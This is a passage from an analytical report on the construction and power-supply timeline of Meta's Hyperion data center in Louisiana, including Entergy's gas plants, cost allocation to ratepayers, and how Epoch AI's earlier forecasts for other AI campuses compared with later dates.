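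Earthjustice's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe* reported that the commission declined to investigate. That left the question about the guarantee unanswered.

Meta has accepted a longer, 20-year contract for the seven further plants. Its minimum charges cover each year's share of the construction cost, Entergy's return, fixed operating costs, taxes and insurance. But the contract starts in 2028, before all the plants are ready, and Entergy will spread the cost of the three in Pointe Coupee over 32 years. Entergy estimates that about 75% of the cost of the plants and batteries will be paid off when the contract ends. Arbaje puts the remainder at about $3.4 billion. If Meta left sooner, Entergy could ask to keep the plants and charge its other customers for the remaining cost.

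Those customers would pay some costs even if Meta stayed. The minimum charges don't cover fuel, major maintenance or reserved space on gas pipelines, which Entergy recovers from all customers through a shared fuel charge. Meta's share depends on how much electricity it uses, so if the campus used less than forecast, other customers would pay more of the fixed pipeline cost.

Entergy replies that bills will be lower with the project than without it. Phillip May, who runs Entergy Louisiana, told Louisiana Economic Development that Meta is paying the full cost of the infrastructure it needs "during the 20-year term of its service agreement". Entergy estimates that the two agreements together will save its customers about $2.65 billion. Peterson says Meta has worked with Entergy to make sure other consumers "aren't paying our costs". Meta did not respond when reporters asked about the groups'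 testimony in August.

Those assurances mostly cover the years when Meta is a customer, while the groups worry most about what happens afterward. Entergy can sell the power to someone else if Meta leaves, and T&D World reports another 7 to 12 GW of possible data center deals in the parent company's pipeline. Those deals would help if Meta left for its own reasons, but much less if demand for AI fell everywhere.

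The projected savings also have a thin margin. For the second agreement, Entergy expects $30.4 billion in revenue against $28.5 billion in costs over 20 years, a gain of $1.9 billion. If Meta doesn't renew, the gain falls to $991 million, and a 3.5% rise in costs would erase that smaller gain. The estimated capital cost of the power project for the first phase rose by about 12% in May 2026. The 3.5% margin comes from Entergy's own numbers, but the groups' figures come from witnesses they hired. Cathy Kunkel, who wrote IEEFA's report, testified for the groups in the first case, so her report is not independent support.

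Arbaje wants the commission to consider the seven proposed plants in stages, so it can see how much power Meta uses before approving the rest. If it approved only the four in Richland Parish, Entergy would have seven plants in all for Hyperion. At a peak PUE of 1.35, they could supply about 3.9 GW of IT power. Meta would then need a later approval or another source of electricity to reach 5 GW.

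## What has been built, and what the timetable depends on

By September 19, 2026, 21 months after Meta began clearing land at Holly Ridge, four of the nine first-phase buildings had finished roofs and nearly all their cooling equipment. The power plants are at a much earlier stage. Hyperion's start date therefore depends mostly on electricity, and on whether Meta can get some before Entergy's new plants are running.

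### The construction record

Epoch AI dates the first land clearing to December 20, 2024. By October 19, 2025, foundations for the main buildings were under way, in a layout that matched that year's architectural renderings. Goldman (2026), in *Meta's Hyperion AI data center will sprawl to four times the size*, put the workforce at more than 3,700 in early February. Epoch's notes for the next two dates describe individual buildings:

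| Building | April 19, 2026 | September 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Roof finished, cooling well advanced | Complete, cooling nearly installed |
| 3 | Roof and cooling in progress | Complete, cooling nearly installed |
| 4 | Not described | Under construction |
| 5 | Not described | Roof almost complete, cooling in progress |
| 6 | Roof and cooling in progress | Roof complete, cooling nearly installed |
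| 7 | Not described | Roof and cooling nearly complete |
| 8 | Not described | Building and cooling under construction |
| 9 | Not described | Outline visible |

Building 9 is the most likely to be late. The first 16 buildings at Amazon's Indiana campus took 22 months to go from visible foundations to operation, according to Epoch AI's entry for the campus, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. At that pace Building 9 would be ready in about July 2028, or a little later if its foundations had not actually begun in September. So Epoch's assumption that all nine buildings will be ready by the end of 2028 looks reasonable, with a few months to spare.

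Entergy broke ground on the two power plants in Richland Parish in December 2025, a year after work on the campus began. Louisiana Economic Development's *Entergy Louisiana Breaks Ground on New, State-of-the-Art Generation Facilities* calls the two plants the Franklin Farms Power Station. At the end of September 2026, Mckendry reported that work was also under way on the transmission project, which includes a high-voltage line of roughly 60 miles, but did not say that work had started on the third plant, at Waterford.

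*Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that one of the plants has already gone over its original budget, though that doesn't have to delay its opening. Industrial Info Resources, which tracks industrial projects, gives mid-2029 for the Franklin Farms plants, about six months later than the schedule Epoch uses. If that is right, Epoch's 1,117 MW moves into 2029 as well. The second step has even less room for delay, because Entergy's target for Waterford is the very end of 2029 and any slip would take it into 2030.

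### Whether buildings can start before the gas plants

Epoch AI's rule allows 150 days after the roof is finished for contractors to fit out the interior, install server racks and connect the network. Buildings 1 and 2 still lacked some of their cooling in mid-September, when the 150 days ran out, so they would have missed that date even with enough electricity.

The rule also looks a bit optimistic. In Indiana, Building 11 had a finished roof by May 10, 2025, and Epoch counts it as running from December 23, more than seven months later. For two later buildings there, Epoch allowed nine months because the adjacent cooling units were incomplete and the buildings still needed commissioning (the tests before full operation). If the Hyperion buildings also took nine months, Buildings 1 and 2 would be ready by January 2027 and Buildings 3 and 6 by June 2027. On Epoch's timeline, all four would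 then stand idle for 18 months or more.

Meta could avoid some of that wait by drawing on Entergy's existing power plants. In June 2025, Entergy Louisiana broke ground on the Smalling Substation, a 55-acre facility funded by Meta that will connect the campus to the grid (Entergy Louisiana, 2025).

If the nine buildings are the same size, each has about 229 MW of IT power and draws about 310 MW at a peak PUE of 1.35. Epoch's total for the end of 2029 already implies that Hyperion will take roughly 520 MW from the wider grid, beyond what the three new plants can produce. That is enough to run one building and most of another. If Entergy can spare that much in 2029, it may be able to spare some of it in 2027 or 2028.

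Stargate Abilene provides a precedent. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an existing 200 MW substation had enough capacity for the first two buildings while a 1 GW substation and half of the ten on-site gas turbines were still unfinished. The first building was running by late September 2025 and the second by late December. But Abilene's buildings have only 103 MW of IT power each, so a supply that was enough for two of them would not fully power one at Hyperion.

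The main argument for waiting is that a substation delivers electricity but doesn't generate it. Entergy has told the commission that its existing supply, even with the three approved plants, can't serve the expansion, which needs more than 1 GW. This suggests that Entergy has little power to spare, though it doesn't rule out Entergy finding 300 MW for a first building in 2027.

Meta has let finished buildings sit idle before. Its Prometheus data center in Ohio houses some of its computers in large weatherproof tents, powered by gas plants next to them. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes twelve tents in the north of the site that looked complete on August 31, 2026, but their gas plants weren't ready. Epoch expected six of the tents to start operating at the end of November and the other six in July 2028, when another gas plant should be ready, 22 months after the tents looked finished.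 Epoch calls the July 2028 date conservative. The comparison is imperfect, since Hyperion will have a large grid connection and its buildings presumably cost far more than tents.

If a building sits idle, Meta can limit the waste by delaying its purchase of the computers, which Epoch estimates are about two-thirds of the data center's full cost. Buying later would probably also get it faster chips.

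Meta's disclosures about timing suggest that it will wait for the gas plants, but they don't settle the question. Its engineers said the cluster would begin to come online in 2028, which could mean any point in the year, and the lease dates imply that the first lease starts in 2029. It seems quite possible that Meta will start running one or two buildings before the gas plants are ready, which would make Epoch's projection of zero for nearly all of 2028 too low. Meta is much less likely to run all four of the most advanced buildings before then, because they would draw about 1.24 GW, roughly the peak demand of New Orleans.

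### Work on the added 1,400 acres

At least preliminary work had started by February 2026 on the expansion site, west of the original campus. Goldman reported that *Fortune* had seen heavy equipment, workers, utility markings and portable facilities there, all consistent with early site preparation. Permits were posted, but *Fortune* could not read them from the public road. Half a dozen people connected with companies working on or around the site said the land was bought for a second phase. Meta declined to comment.

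Epoch's notes from September 19 describe nine buildings and no others. This is only weak evidence that Meta had not yet laid foundations on the adjacent new land, because the entry tracks the first phase and Epoch might not have described early work there.

How soon could new buildings be ready? For the nine buildings that Microsoft plans to add at its Fairwater campus, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* assumes an average of two years from grading, or leveling the ground, to operation. Applying that to Hyperion gives a wide range of dates, depending on when Meta starts grading:

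| Grading starts | Operation after two years, with power available |
|---|---|
| February 2026, if *Fortune* saw the start of grading | February 2028 |
| January 2027, after the commission's vote | January 2029 |
| December 2027 | December 2029 |

Two years may be too short, because Fairwater's first building took 33 months from land clearing. At that pace, the first date in the table would move to November 2028. The remaining 2.9 GW would also require about 13 more buildings of the present size, and Meta is unlikely to finish them all at the same time.

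Even so, Meta has time to put up some expansion buildings before the end of 2029, and with enough electricity it could exceed Epoch's projected 2,064 MW that year. But the seven additional gas plants still need the commission's approval and probably will not open until the early 2030s, so buildings that Meta started now could wait even longer for power than those of the first phase.

### Epoch's record at other sites

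When it launched its database in November 2025, Epoch AI published dates for several other large campuses, mostly for reaching 1 GW of facility power. Epoch's current entries give IT power, which is multiplied here by Epoch's usual peak PUE (1.2 for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and 1.4 for the others) to get facility power. The later dates come from the entries already named and from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*.

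| Site | Milestone | Date given in November 2025 | Later date | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1 GW | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | 1 GW | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 1 GW | March 2026 | None; about 0.76 GW in June 2026 | Smaller site |
| Prometheus | 1 GW | May 2026 | July 2027, projected | 14 months |
| Stargate Abilene | 1 GW | July 2026 | November 2026 | 4 months |
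| Fairwater Wisconsin | First phase | March 2026 | April 2026 | 1 month |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Full site | September 2027 | May 2028, projected | 8 months |

Every date moved later. Most of the delays are short, but Epoch made the 1 GW forecasts only two to eight months ahead, for sites where it could already see much of the equipment. Its two dates for Hyperion are 25 and 37 months after the November 2026 update.

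Some of the changes have causes other than construction delays. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 Epoch removed several buildings from Prometheus after an industry expert said they were not for the AI cluster. The site now takes longer to reach 1 GW partly because Epoch counts fewer of its buildings. At a peak PUE of 1.4 instead of 1.2, Prometheus would reach 1 GW in January 2027. Microsoft redesigned the second part of Fairwater Wisconsin, which accounts for at least some of the eight months.

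Epoch's timeline for Abilene was more clearly wrong. Epoch had thought Buildings 3 and 4 were already running until a post by Oracle, which owns the chips, implied that only 200 MW was operational on April 22, 2026. Epoch then changed its estimated date for those buildings to late May and pushed back the date for the last two from July to November.

The later dates are also less certain than they look, because many are Epoch's own estimates from satellite images. For Fairwater's first building, Epoch uses the date of a Microsoft post from April. Oladimeji (2026) reports in *Microsoft's First Data Center at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin Campus Now Operational* that the company didn't confirm full operation until June 23, which would make the delay three months. But Microsoft's chief executive had described the site as ahead of schedule, so Epoch must have forecast an earlier date than Microsoft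 had planned.

Capacity can also come online earlier than projected. In August, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to stay at 946 MW of IT power until February 2027, but by late November it listed the data center at 1,246 MW.

### The dispute over data center delays

Figures for the whole industry look much worse than Epoch's record. Sightline Climate, a data firm, estimated in February 2026 that 30% to 50% of the data center projects planned for that year would be late. Its list had 140 projects with 16 GW of demand, according to Hiar's *Data center construction delays grow* (2026). Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) adds that up to 11 GW of 2026 capacity showed no sign of construction, although a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. For 2025, Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports that Sightline counted 110 planned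 projects, of which 26% were late and another 10% had quietly changed their target dates.

The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks such numbers mostly reflect unrealistic announcements. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue that Sightline gives too much weight to huge projects from inexperienced developers, many without financing or equipment, that were never going to open in 2026. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast for North American capacity at the end of 2026 by about 1% for data centers that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by under 5% for colocation, where a developer builds the space and rents it out.

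SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts, and a forecast that hardly changes could still be wrong. But the company makes a good point about what belongs in the count, and *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), by the satellite firm SynMax, partly supports it. The report found that build times had fallen by five months for projects that break ground.

Data centers can still fall behind schedule after construction starts. Tom's Hardware reported that SynMax saw possible delays at about 40% of AI data center sites under construction, which the companies involved denied. One of these sites was a 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, for Oracle and OpenAI, due for delivery in the second half of 2026. In early April, only one of its six cleared plots showed signs of construction.

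Hyperion's first phase is funded and has an experienced owner and nine buildings in progress, so Sightline's 30% to 50% is a poor guide to its chances. An Oracle campus in New Mexico, one of SemiAnalysis's examples, is a closer parallel. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect 2029 because the pipeline to fuel its on-site power has not cleared federal review. Entergy is in a better position because it has approval for the first three plants and construction has started on two. But Hyperion could also be late if its power supply is not finished when its buildings are.

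The power supply is already affecting Hyperion's timetable. In November 2025, Epoch found that the campuses it tracked needed between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of facility power. Hyperion would need four years, at which point it would go from nothing to 1,117 MW of IT power, or about 1.5 GW for the whole facility. Some other sites now exceed that range too. Based on the dates used above, Fairwater Wisconsin would take 4.8 years and Prometheus, which Meta built up piecemeal from 2022, would take 5.2.

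With enough electricity, Hyperion's four most advanced buildings could pass 1 GW of facility power by about June 2027, two and a half years after land clearing began. Epoch's timeline is a year and a half longer because the buildings have to wait for the gas plants.
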